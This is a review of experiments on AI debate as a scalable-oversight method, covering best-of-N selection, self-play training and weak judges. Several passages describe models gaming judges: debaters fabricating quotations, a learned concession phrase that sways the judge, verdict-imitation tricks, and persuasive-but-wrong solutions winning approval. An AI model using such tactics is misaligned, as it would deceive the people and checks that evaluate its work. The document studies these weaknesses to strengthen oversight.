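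This makes it less likely that the debaters were winning through quirks of GPT-4-Turbo. It doesn't rule out weaknesses that all three models share, such as a preference for longer arguments, which the word limit was meant to control. When the team replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that turns a model into an assistant, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened. GPT-4-Base was strongly biased towards answers in one position, so it may have been bad at recognizing good arguments.

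Human judges are a more independent test. They were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, than with any version of GPT-4. But their accuracy was about the same for the two weaker debaters, even though the model judges had rated them 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models.

The human results also don't show that selection raises accuracy. In the weeks before the final test, the team ran seven smaller experiments with human judges, varying the prompts and the amount of optimization. Judges who read transcripts of GPT-4 debates were right 86% to 92% of the time in every experiment, including the first, which used no selection. The questions changed each time, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the upward trend with human judges depends on replacing weak models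 with GPT-4, which presumably also understands the stories better. The evidence from model judges is more direct, because their accuracy rose when the same model chose from more arguments.

The unselected debaters in that first experiment did much better than the GPT-4 debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges were right 78% of the time. Selection can't explain the difference. More careful prompts are a more likely reason, since Khan and colleagues had the debaters plan privately before each argument and told them to attack their opponent in the second round, though the judges and questions also differed.

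### The role of quotations

Debaters with higher Elo ratings used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. The model judge's prompt included an instruction not to trust unverified quotations. So persuasiveness, as measured by the Elo ratings, is at least partly the ability to find real evidence, which is easier when arguing for the correct answer.

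Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotations or the arguments around them. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate, because a debater could lie about the story more freely. With quotations alone, the judge was much more accurate than with both. Michael and colleagues had left open whether their judges would have done just as well without the arguments. For a GPT-4-Turbo judge, at least, the arguments reduced accuracy because they helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, even in debates that supposedly show the benefits of persuasion.

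The benefits of debate are therefore hard to separate from those of a reliable quotation checker. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a checker, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to rely on other checkable evidence, such as trusted sources or simulations.

### What the selection could have missed

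Khan and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" that debate brings out the truth under optimal play, and suggest that training models to win debates may make them more truthful. That claim is cautious, but there are several reasons why the truth might not win under optimization even though the honest side gained more from selection.

Best-of-N can only choose arguments that the model already sometimes writes. Suppose one misleading argument would fool the judge almost every time, but the model writes it only once in a thousand attempts. The chance that it appears among 16 samples is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. But a model rewarded for using that argument in training could learn to use it constantly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later went beyond selection by changing the debater's weights, the numbers that determine what a model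 writes.

The developers had also trained these models to be helpful and honest, so debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. Refinement made this more common, since following the critic's feedback sometimes required evidence that didn't exist. When the team gave the dishonest side tips on deception, those debaters tended to admit that they were defending the wrong answer. The team revised the prompts many times to reduce the problem, and chose QuALITY partly because models conceded less often on it than on other tests.

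When the dishonest debater concedes, it gives the judge the correct answer. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from the models' reluctance to lie rather than from the difficulty of lying. A model that has learned to be dishonest wouldn't have this reluctance. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate is suitable for deceptive models.

The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story, and debate did not help the judge when the same team removed that advantage. When GPT-4 debated MMLU exam questions in front of Claude 2, a weaker model, the judge did no better than it had without the debate. When GPT-4 judged its own debates, it did worse on nine of ten tests than it had without them. The team thought that the weaker judge was too poor at weighing arguments, and that a judge who can see the whole question may ignore the debate. *Debate Training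 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes later results without an information advantage as more mixed.

### Selection against a real opponent

The placeholder is a problem as well. An argument that looks convincing next to an empty reply may fall apart when a real opponent answers it. Let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge gives to a debater's answer after reading argument a and reply c. Khan and colleagues' method picks the argument that maximizes J(a, c₀), where c₀ is always the placeholder. A debater facing a capable opponent should instead maximize

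min_c J(a, c)

which is the score of argument a after the most damaging reply to it.

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, approximated this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, using debates over one proposed answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a solution to a problem, a second copy argued that the solution was wrong, and in some versions the first copy replied. Neither could concede, so the critic had to attack even correct solutions and the solver had to defend even wrong ones. The main judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the solution was correct.

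The 28 problems came from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), mathematical proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean (miniF2F) and visual puzzles on grids (ARC-AGI-1). The team picked problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved in 5% to 60% of attempts. For each problem, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Each problem took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500.

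With all of these samples scored, the team could calculate the effect of any amount of selection. If the solutions are in order from worst (1) to best (50), the chance that best-of-n picks the one in position r is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1 and about an 18% chance when n = 10. The same formula, with the order reversed, selects the critic's most damaging criticisms. A solution's score is the average of the judge's verdicts after those criticisms, and these scores are then used to select the solver's solution.

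Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solution was correct, whereas Khan and colleagues measured how often the judge was correct. If a developer used debate for training, the trained model's accuracy would matter most, and that accuracy can improve even if the judge is often wrong.

Without a critic, selecting the most persuasive solutions to the programming problems led the judge to approve more of them, though fewer were correct. This effect, called judge hacking, appeared after very little optimization. The same happened on the Lean problems, but on the grid puzzles accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming and Lean problems and made more of the selected solutions correct. Adding the solver's reply improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on Lean. Giving the solver more room to think, to match the length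 of the debate, helped less than debate on programming and puzzles but more on Lean.

Choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms did not significantly change accuracy compared with using ordinary ones, nor did optimizing the reply. This result is awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on both sides playing as well as they can. But Arcadia Alignment regards the question as open, because the problems may have been too easy to need a better critic, the solver may not have been under enough pressure, and there were too few problems to detect small gains.

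A follow-up comment on the post adds another reason. Even for the unoptimized critic, the team had averaged the judge's verdicts over many criticisms of the same solution. Averaging alone helped a lot, while selecting the harshest criticisms added very little, except on programming problems with a reply. An ordinary training run might use only one criticism per solution, so it wouldn't get the benefit of averaging.

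The effect also varied between problems. A better critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where it could find a specific input on which the solution failed. One of these problems asks for the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. Sonnet 4.6 guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single example. In a weak criticism, the critic tried several cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all, and the judge gave the solution a 59% probability of being correct. In a stronger one, the critic took two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6, and said that the correct answer was 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

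The formula is wrong, but so is the criticism. After the first step, the walker has visited one end. Each later attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the walker needs two attempts on average, and the correct answer is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false calculation that it evidently didn't check. A critic could presumably exploit the same weakness to defeat a correct solution, which is a reason to include the solver's reply as well.

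To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning. As a result, critics often raised several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Its method also treats every problem separately, so it can't detect a trick that a model learns on one problem and uses on all the others. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their models instead of selecting arguments, found that the main benefit of debate emerged only as training progressed.

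## Training models to win debates through self-play

Training goes further than best-of-N by changing the model itself. The model writes an argument, a judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring arguments more likely. A team at Anthropic in 2023 and one at NYU in 2024 trained models this way with questions from QuALITY.

Both teams used self-play, so the same model learned to defend both the right and wrong answers to each question. The reward depended only on how much the judge believed the debater, and nobody told the debater which side was correct.

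### Opening statements at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan's team wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had gone badly because the models ignored their opponents and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds. The team therefore dropped the later rounds and had each debater write a single opening statement without seeing the other's, so debaters could only guess at the objections they would face.

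The judge read the question, the two answers and the two statements, but not the story. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones. The team set no limit on quotation. It was ready to penalize debaters who tried to copy out the whole story, but never had to, because the amount of quoted text stayed about the same throughout training.

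One question asks where a man named Dan takes a creature called Blote in a flying machine, and the options are a time machine factory and a prison. Blote wants a time machine, and the dishonest debater quoted at length a passage in which Dan finds a firm called "Time, Incorporated" in the phone book. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which Dan mutters "This is where they do time" and the machine passes through a barred door. It also anticipated the case for the factory, arguing that Dan was only pretending to look for one. But the program marked the prison passage as unverified, so the judge had instructions to distrust the best evidence for the correct answer. The check was so strict that a small copying error could have caused this.

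To calculate the reward, the team used the judge's logits, which are the raw scores that a model gives to its possible next words. If the judge's logits for the two answers are ℓ_A and ℓ_B, the debaters' rewards are

r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B and r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A

The two rewards always sum to zero, as in the game Irving and colleagues proposed. The difference between the logits is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the judge thinks answer A is 80% likely, the odds are 4 to 1, so debater A gets ln 4, or about 1.39, and debater B gets −1.39. The team first added a second reward for writing text that people tend to prefer, but later found that the debaters learned much the same without it.

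The judge also started out as a version of Claude 2, so it was roughly as capable as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it had no access to the story. While the debaters learned to persuade the judge, the team trained it to predict the correct answers from their arguments.

Training the judge alongside the debater turned out to be necessary. In the first trials, where the judge didn't learn, the debater discovered a phrase that made the judge more likely to side with it. When defending a wrong answer, the debater always began by conceding that the other answer might appear correct at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favored its own. This was a mild case of judge hacking that nobody had scripted. It stopped once the judge was learning too, probably because the answer key taught the judge that this phrase tends to accompany wrong answers.

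### A better judge, but no clear benefit from better debaters

The team tested the models on 500 questions not used in training. For comparison, it trained another judge on the same answer key without showing it any arguments.

| Training step | Accuracy with arguments | Accuracy without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge without arguments only memorized the answers to its training questions, which didn't help it with new ones. The judge that read arguments must therefore have become better at weighing them. But 67% is a high score for a judge that knows nothing about the story, so the wording of many questions probably hinted at the answer. Reading the arguments added about 6 points at the start and 11 at the end.

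The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge, since each figure in the table is an average over all the debaters, weak and strong. Training also made the debaters more persuasive. It raised their Elo ratings, which rose further when the team also selected their best arguments with best-of-N. But when debaters of different strengths argued in front of the same judge, the judge's accuracy didn't depend strongly on their skill. Radhakrishnan thought this probably reflected the limits of the models of the time, and he didn't regard it as clear evidence against debate.

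The team also matched stronger debaters with weaker ones, and accuracy then depended heavily on which side had the better debater. The fully trained judge did better than the untrained one, but a more skilled liar could still overcome much of the advantage of arguing for the truth. The accuracy figures from self-play don't show this problem because both debaters have the same skill. The problem matters for the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an honest debater was supposed to beat any liar.

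Improving the judge also required known answers, which developers won't have for the questions debate is meant to settle. Radhakrishnan planned to train the judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze it while the debaters trained on a new task, but his team didn't have enough suitable tasks to try this. Kenton and colleagues did keep a weak judge frozen in their 2026 training runs.

### Teaching a small model to debate

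The NYU experiment also optimized debaters to win, but unlike Anthropic's, it kept the judge fixed and compared debate with consultancy. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael describe it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, that had been modified to read long texts. Debates had two rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so only their second speeches could answer the opponent. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had trained separately.

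Llama-3-8B debated very badly before training. In one test question, the debaters argue over whether a man in a story wants to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. One copy of the untrained model opened with "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge" and quoted nothing from the story. Its opponent, another copy, argued that the girlfriend couldn't be ready for marriage because she cared so much about punctuality.

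The team therefore started with supervised training, in which Llama-3-8B learned to imitate example speeches before it received any reward for winning. The debaters imitated 564 speeches by skilled people, from the debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo, each of which Khan and colleagues had selected from 32 candidates. The consultants imitated a similar mixture of consultancy speeches.

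For the next stage, the team needed pairs of speeches defending the same side at the same point in a debate, with a score for each. It produced them by letting debates branch:

1. One debater writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. This creates two versions of the first round.
2. In each version, the debater writes two alternative second speeches, and the opponent again writes one. There are now four finished debates.
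3. The judge reads all four and states how confident it is in the debater's answer.
4. A second speech gets the confidence from the one debate it appears in. An opening speech gets the average from the two debates that follow from it.

Suppose one opening leads to two debates that end with the judge at 70% and 50%, and another leads to two that end at 60% and 20%. The openings score the averages, 60% and 40%. An opening that invites a damaging reply tends to score badly, because the opponent gets to reply. This improves on the method of Khan and colleagues, who scored each argument against a placeholder.

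Each question produces three pairs per side, one of openings and two of second speeches, so 1,252 questions yield 7,512 pairs. The team trained the model on these, had the improved model produce another 7,512, and then went back to the imitation model and trained it on both sets together. With only two rounds of self-play, the debater has few chances to discover an unusual deception, and the training method also penalizes it for moving too far from its starting model.

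### Turning the judge's confidence into a training signal

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one text to another without running a full reinforcement learning algorithm. Take two speeches, y₁ and y₂, written in response to the same prompt. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the model in training would write speech y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model would write it. DPO defines the strength of the model's preference for y₁ as

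P_θ = σ(β [log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π_θ(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the training has boosted y₁ than y₂. It is zero when training starts, so P_θ is 50%. The constant β, which the team set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method discourages large changes.

Ordinary DPO only knows which speech did better, and it pushes P_θ towards 100% whether the judge's confidence differed by one point or by fifty. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use the size of the difference. They turned the two rewards, r₁ and r₂, into a target:

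P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

The reward is the judge's confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and γ is 7 for debate. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) + αL_SFT

The first two terms are smallest when the model's preference P_θ equals the target P. The last term, which has very little weight (α = 0.005), trains the model to raise the absolute probability of the better speech.

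If one speech leaves the judge at 80% and the other at 60%, the target is σ(7 × 0.2), or about 80%. Ignoring the small last term, P_θ reaches this target when the expression in square brackets equals 1.4/0.5 = 2.8. Since e^2.8 is about 16, the ratio of the better speech's probability to the other's should grow to about 16 times its starting value. If the speeches leave the judge at 61% and 60%, the target is about 52%, and the ratio needs to grow by only about 15%. Near-ties therefore barely affect the model, whereas ordinary DPO would treat them like decisive wins.

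The team also tried using the logarithm of the confidence, or the logarithm of the odds, as the reward. The odds version is essentially Radhakrishnan's reward. It rewards a rise from 90% to 99% much more than one from 50% to 59%, while plain confidence rewards both equally. After one cycle of training, the debaters trained with the two logarithmic rewards won 41% and 42% of their debates against the one trained with plain confidence. All three beat a debater trained with ordinary DPO.

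### What the debaters and consultants learned

The team trained consultants in the same way, except that they argued for one answer without an opponent. It then tested models from different stages of training on 433 new questions.

| Change over training | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| How often they won | From 31% to 67% of debates, against other versions | From 36% to about 50% of consultancies |
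| Judge accuracy | Up 4 points | No clear trend |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70%, but with wide variation |
| Correlation of win rates between the trained judge and GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of the time against the model that had only learned to imitate. The gain in judge accuracy is small, equivalent to about 17 of the 433 questions, but statistically very clear (p < 10⁻⁶). The team never trained the judge on these debaters' speeches or rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate. Unlike Anthropic's judge, which was trained on the correct answers, this judge was trained on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, about a tenth of which were wrong.

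The consultants also learned to persuade, but mostly in ways that don't help a judge. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. In one printed example, the second speech repeats the first almost word for word. Arnesen and colleagues argue that a simple tactic like repetition works equally well for true and false answers, so rewarding it can't make the judge more accurate. An opponent might discourage such tactics, because unsupported claims look weak next to a speech full of evidence.

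The decline in consultants' quotations may partly reflect a change in format. In the printed example, the trained consultant still quotes the story but puts the passages in ordinary quotation marks instead of marking them for the checking program. If the team counted only marked quotations, it would have missed these. The judge had instructions to ignore unmarked quotations, so they would not have helped the consultant.

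To test whether the models had merely learned to exploit one judge, the team also used GPT-4o as a judge, without any special training. Debaters that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with GPT-4o. This correlation was much weaker for consultants, so part of their improvement seems to have been specific to the judge used to train them. But both judges are OpenAI models and could share weaknesses that this test wouldn't reveal.

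The two training experiments disagree about whether better debaters make judges more accurate. The models, training methods and judges all differed, so there could be several reasons. Rebuttals don't explain the disagreement, because accuracy also rose with skill when the NYU team trained debaters for a single round. One likely reason is that the NYU debater, which started out weak, almost doubled the amount it quoted, while the amount at Anthropic stayed about the same. Khan and colleagues had already found that their model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The four-point gain in accuracy at NYU may therefore come largely from the judge seeing more of the story, and a debater that already quotes well may have less to gain from training.

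### Whether consultancy lost because the judge was too trusting

As Michael objected in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge that Khan and colleagues used, GPT-4-Turbo, accepted consultants' claims too readily. Arnesen and colleagues make the same criticism. This does less damage in a debate, because the judge can't accept both sides. The comparison between debate and consultancy may therefore have measured a flaw in the judge that hurts consultancy more.

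The NYU team met the same problem with its consultants. Before the team had trained either side, the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultants 72% of the time. In preliminary experiments, the team also found two crude ways to fool the judge. A debater could begin and end a speech by restating the question and the debater's answer, or end it with a line imitating a verdict from the judge in the debater's favor. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points when the dishonest side used it.

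The team responded by training the judge on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. It measured the judge's confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to each debater's name, which were better calibrated than the percentages the model wrote. In the preliminary experiments, this kind of training stopped both tricks from working and removed the judge's bias towards consultants. It also improved the judge's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, from 0.29 to 0.17. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the original judge's score.

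With the calibrated judge, stronger consultants no longer lowered accuracy. This supports the criticism, since the decline Khan and colleagues saw seems to have depended on their judge. But stronger consultants didn't raise accuracy either. It averaged 68% in consultancy and 77% in debate, so an overly trusting judge can't be the whole reason debate does better.

The calibrated judge also had an unrealistic advantage. It was told that half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, and that it should become suspicious if a consultant's arguments were weaker than expected for a correct answer. Someone rating an AI system's work doesn't usually know how often the system is wrong. A trusting judge may be a more realistic model of that person, even if it makes the experiment less controlled.

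### Three kinds of consultancy

In ordinary consultancy, which Arnesen and colleagues call single consultancy, even a well-calibrated judge hears only one side. They added two versions to find out which features of debate help. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two judgments. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together and gives a single judgment. In both versions, the consultants never see each other's speeches. They are the same models as in single consultancy, so they were trained to persuade a judge who hears nobody else.

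Ensembling corrects for a judge who is equally trusting towards everyone. Let p_A be the judge's confidence in answer A after hearing its consultant, and p_B the confidence in answer B after hearing the other. The combined probability of A is

(p_A + (1 − p_B))/2

The ensemble's combined probability of A is above 50% whenever the judge's confidence in A's consultant (p_A) is greater than in B's (p_B). Suppose A is correct, and the judge believes A's consultant with 90% confidence and B's with 80%. In single consultancy, the judge is right after hearing A's consultant and wrong after hearing B's, for an accuracy of 50%. The combined probability of A is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 55%, so the ensemble gets the question right.

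| Protocol | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the protocol above it |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | Evidence for both answers, with any general bias towards consultants cancelled out |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Direct comparison of the two cases |
| Debate | 77% | Training against an opponent, and a chance to reply |

These figures are averages over all stages of training. Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore comes from showing the judge a case for each answer, which doesn't require the two sides to interact. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested double consultancy, so part of the advantage they found for debate could have the same explanation.

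Accuracy rose as the models became more skilled at debate, but not as they became more skilled at double consultancy. This matters more for scalable oversight than a two-point difference in accuracy, because the method has to keep working with stronger models. But the trend covers only the range from a weak 8-billion-parameter debater to a somewhat better one.

The remaining gap between debate and double consultancy was also larger on difficult questions. The team classed a question as difficult if the imitation-trained debater, when asked which answer it would rather defend, picked the wrong one. It picked the correct answer on 66% of questions, and on those, judges were right in 82.5% of debates and 82.2% of double consultancies. On the difficult questions, judges were right in 65.7% of debates and 62.0% of double consultancies. Debate may therefore help most when the debater would pick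 the wrong answer, though there were only about 150 such questions.

Another complaint about all of these consultancies is that they force a model to argue for an answer it may not believe. Neither judge calibration nor a second consultant addresses this. *Open consultancy* lets the model choose its side, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls this a cleaner baseline because the consultant isn't penalized for having to defend falsehoods.

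### Little sign of refutation

In theory, debate works because each side exposes the other's mistakes, as Bob does in the prime-counting example. If the NYU debates worked this way, giving debaters a chance to reply should have made a clear difference.

Judges were as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side had seen the other's speech, as after two. In the preliminary experiments, which also had only one round, double consultancy had done as well as debate. Arnesen and colleagues had hoped that longer debates or more capable models would show the value of interaction. They conclude that either the debaters fail to refute each other or the judge doesn't benefit when they do.

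The transcripts suggest that the debaters are a large part of the problem. In the debate about the girlfriend, the trained debater defending "to live with him for awhile" found excellent evidence in a rehearsed proposal that includes the words "Will you be provisionally mine?" Its opponent quoted another rehearsed line, in which the man says he'll need a wife "for at least a year or two", as proof that he wanted to marry her forever. The first debater could have pointed out that a year or two isn't forever. Instead it claimed that the quotation wasn't in the story, and then quoted the same sentence as the correct version. In its opening speech, it had accused the opponent of inventing quotations before the opponent had written anything.

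Training taught the model to find evidence, but apparently not to reason about it. In another debate, about how often a Mrs. Perkins meets an actress named Darling, the debater arguing for "Twice" opened with verified quotations describing two meetings. In its second speech, it quoted nothing and kept repeating that "Twice" was correct. Its opponent objected that the second meeting was between Darling and her companion, although the quoted sentence says that they both sat down across from Mrs. Perkins.

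Even when debaters reply poorly, an opponent can still be useful by changing what the model learns in training. The one-round experiments test this best. With one round, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, who reads one speech for each answer. The only difference is that the debaters were trained to win when judged alongside an opponent, while the consultants were trained alone. Judges were equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start of training. From halfway through training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant wasn't statistically significant. Competition seems to have taught the model to write more useful opening speeches, which would help explain why debate did slightly better despite such poor replies.

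These experiments suggest that training two sides to compete can produce better evidence for a judge, at least when a short quotation can settle the question. They don't show that a model can expose a good lie, which debate relies on, because both the lies and the replies to them were bad. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was also far more capable than the debaters it supervised, whereas debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters. In his talk, Michael said that models weren't yet very good at either debating or judging, and that a competitive result would probably take as much human feedback and investment as companies already put into training their assistants.

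## Weaker judges and debaters who choose their side

In the Google DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues reversed the NYU team's arrangement by giving a strong debater weaker judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote all the arguments in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Far stronger models have since replaced all four.

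Kenton and colleagues also wanted some of the debaters' advantage to come from skill, not only from reading a text the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues had taken their main results from a single reading task. Kenton's team used nine tasks with 128 questions each, which required about five million model calls.

### Reading, reasoning and images

| Task | Questions | Debaters' advantage over a weaker judge |
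|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | Hidden story, and skill |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | Hidden article, and skill |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | Hidden expert explanation, and skill |
| GPQA | The same science questions, without the explanation | Skill |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | Skill |
| GSM8KQA | School math problems with short programs as answers | Skill |
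| PrOntoQA | Logical deductions from invented facts | Skill |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Skill |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | None, since only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images |

In one math problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The two answers are short Python programs, only one of which gives the right result, five hours. To make each pair, the team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs for the problem, ran them all, and kept a correct one and a faulty one. The judge sees both programs in full, so it needs the debaters only if it can't find the fault by itself.

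In PrOntoQA, the two answers are chains of reasoning about made-up facts such as "Fae is a cat". The team made the false chain by changing "is" to "is not", or "is not" to "is", in the correct one. Again, the judge has all the information needed to pick the correct answer.

These tasks come closer to a capability gap than QuALITY does, but not by much. The programs in GSM8KQA, for instance, solve only grade-school math problems. For most of the multiple-choice tests, the team also picked the wrong answer at random from the options, whereas the earlier QuALITY experiments had used the most tempting one. A random wrong answer is easier to reject, so the judge needs less help.

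### Six ways of getting an answer

Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols:

- **Judge alone:** the judge reads the question and the two answers and picks one.
- **Judge with the article:** the judge also reads the hidden text. This is possible only on the three tasks that have one.
- **Consultancy:** the experimenters assign the consultant's answer. The team ran every question twice, once for each answer.
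- **Debate:** the experimenters assign both sides.
- **Open consultancy:** the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself.
- **Open debate:** one debater, called the protagonist, argues for the answer it would choose, and its opponent has to take the other.

Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and the judge never saw the models' private reasoning. Both debaters wrote at the same time. In each round, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four versions of a debater's argument and picked the one it found most persuasive. Because the model compared the four versions with one another, this method avoided the placeholder that Khan and colleagues used.

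Consultants and debaters had the same limit of 150 words per turn, so debate judges could read twice as much argument per round. Khan and colleagues had given consultants a double allowance to prevent this. But the extra text probably didn't matter much, since cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference in either protocol.

For tasks without hidden text, the most important baseline is the judge's accuracy when it answers alone. On QuALITY, where the text is hidden, an unaided judge can do little more than guess, so almost any information helps. But a judge can work out the answer to a math problem on its own, so if it is no more accurate after a debate, the debate hasn't helped, even if consultancy does much worse.

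### Debate against consultancy and against no help

When the AIs were assigned sides, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on all nine tasks. Khan and colleagues' main finding therefore holds for other models and for tasks without hidden text. The evidence is weaker for the image task. Consultancy is described as significantly worse on that task in the study's main text, but in an appendix the task is listed as the exception to the clear differences between debate and consultancy.

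Debate did less well against the unaided judge.

| Judge | Tasks with hidden text | Text tasks without hidden text | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better than alone | Better than alone (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better than alone | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better than alone | Worse than alone | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

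Kenton and colleagues calculated these p-values with a paired permutation test, which they could use because they tested every protocol on the same questions. For each question, a program randomly swaps the two protocols' results or leaves them as they are, and it repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the random swaps produce a gap as large as the real one.

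Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for the text tasks without hidden text. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from any protocol, and Gemini 1.5 Pro has no capability gap when it judges itself. This is reasonable, but relying on those two judges leaves one result in favor of debate and one inconclusive result. A p-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence when it is the only favorable result among four judges. The team itself summarizes debate's advantage as small or absent.

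Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate led to more accuracy across all the tasks and set-ups in the study, which is true only in comparison with assigned consultancy. Kenton told the magazine that he expects debate to win in principle, because the judge hears both sides and should be better informed. He added that irrelevant details, such as which debater speaks last, can sway a model and may cancel the benefit. His team's test found no significant effect of speaking last, but judges tended to favor the answer in a certain position, and did so more in debate than in the other protocols.

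Every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could read the hidden article, even where debate helped. On those tasks, debate makes up for only part of the information the experimenters withheld, and a developer who could give the judge the article would do better to do so. With a real capability gap, there may be no missing text to provide, because the judge can already see the whole question and still can't answer it.

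### Why the judges gained so little

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had decided wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA and twelve from TruthfulQA.

On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge, and in the twelfth the honest debater argued poorly. The honest debater had often found the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't use it. In the theory of debate, this step is supposed to be easy. In the prime-counting example, Bob says which half of Alice's count is wrong, and the judge only has to do a simple check.

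The mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six of them, half the total, involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater read in a way that suited its answer, so these failures have more to do with the test than with debate. The honest debater argued badly in two debates, and in two more the dishonest debater drew the judge's attention away from part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one debate, and the remaining question couldn't be settled without outside information.

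The PrOntoQA result differs from what Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY, where the honest debater had usually overlooked good evidence. The NYU team left open whether debaters fail to refute each other or judges fail to benefit when they do. In logic, at least, the judge seems to have been the weak point. The sample is only twelve debates, and the judge was as capable as the debaters, but a weaker judge seems unlikely to follow the logic better.

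Kenton and colleagues tried several ways of improving the judges. Adding six worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason in writing before answering either had no effect or made it less accurate, even though written reasoning usually helps models. They suspect that weaker judges then trust their own reasoning over the better reasoning of the debaters. If so, judges that rely on their own reasoning get little from the debate, but they can't catch a persuasive liar without it.

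Their other explanation is that the judges had the wrong training. Developers train models to answer questions directly, and choose training methods partly by how well the models do this, but judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Training the judges on debates might therefore help, as it did in the Anthropic experiment's reading task, where a judge trained on known answers became better at weighing arguments.

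### A small gain from stronger debaters

For the Elo analysis, the team used five debaters. These were the four models writing a single argument each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro again, this time choosing one of four arguments. The debaters wrote only opening arguments. The team sampled 512 pairings of different debaters, with equal numbers from each task, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main judge.

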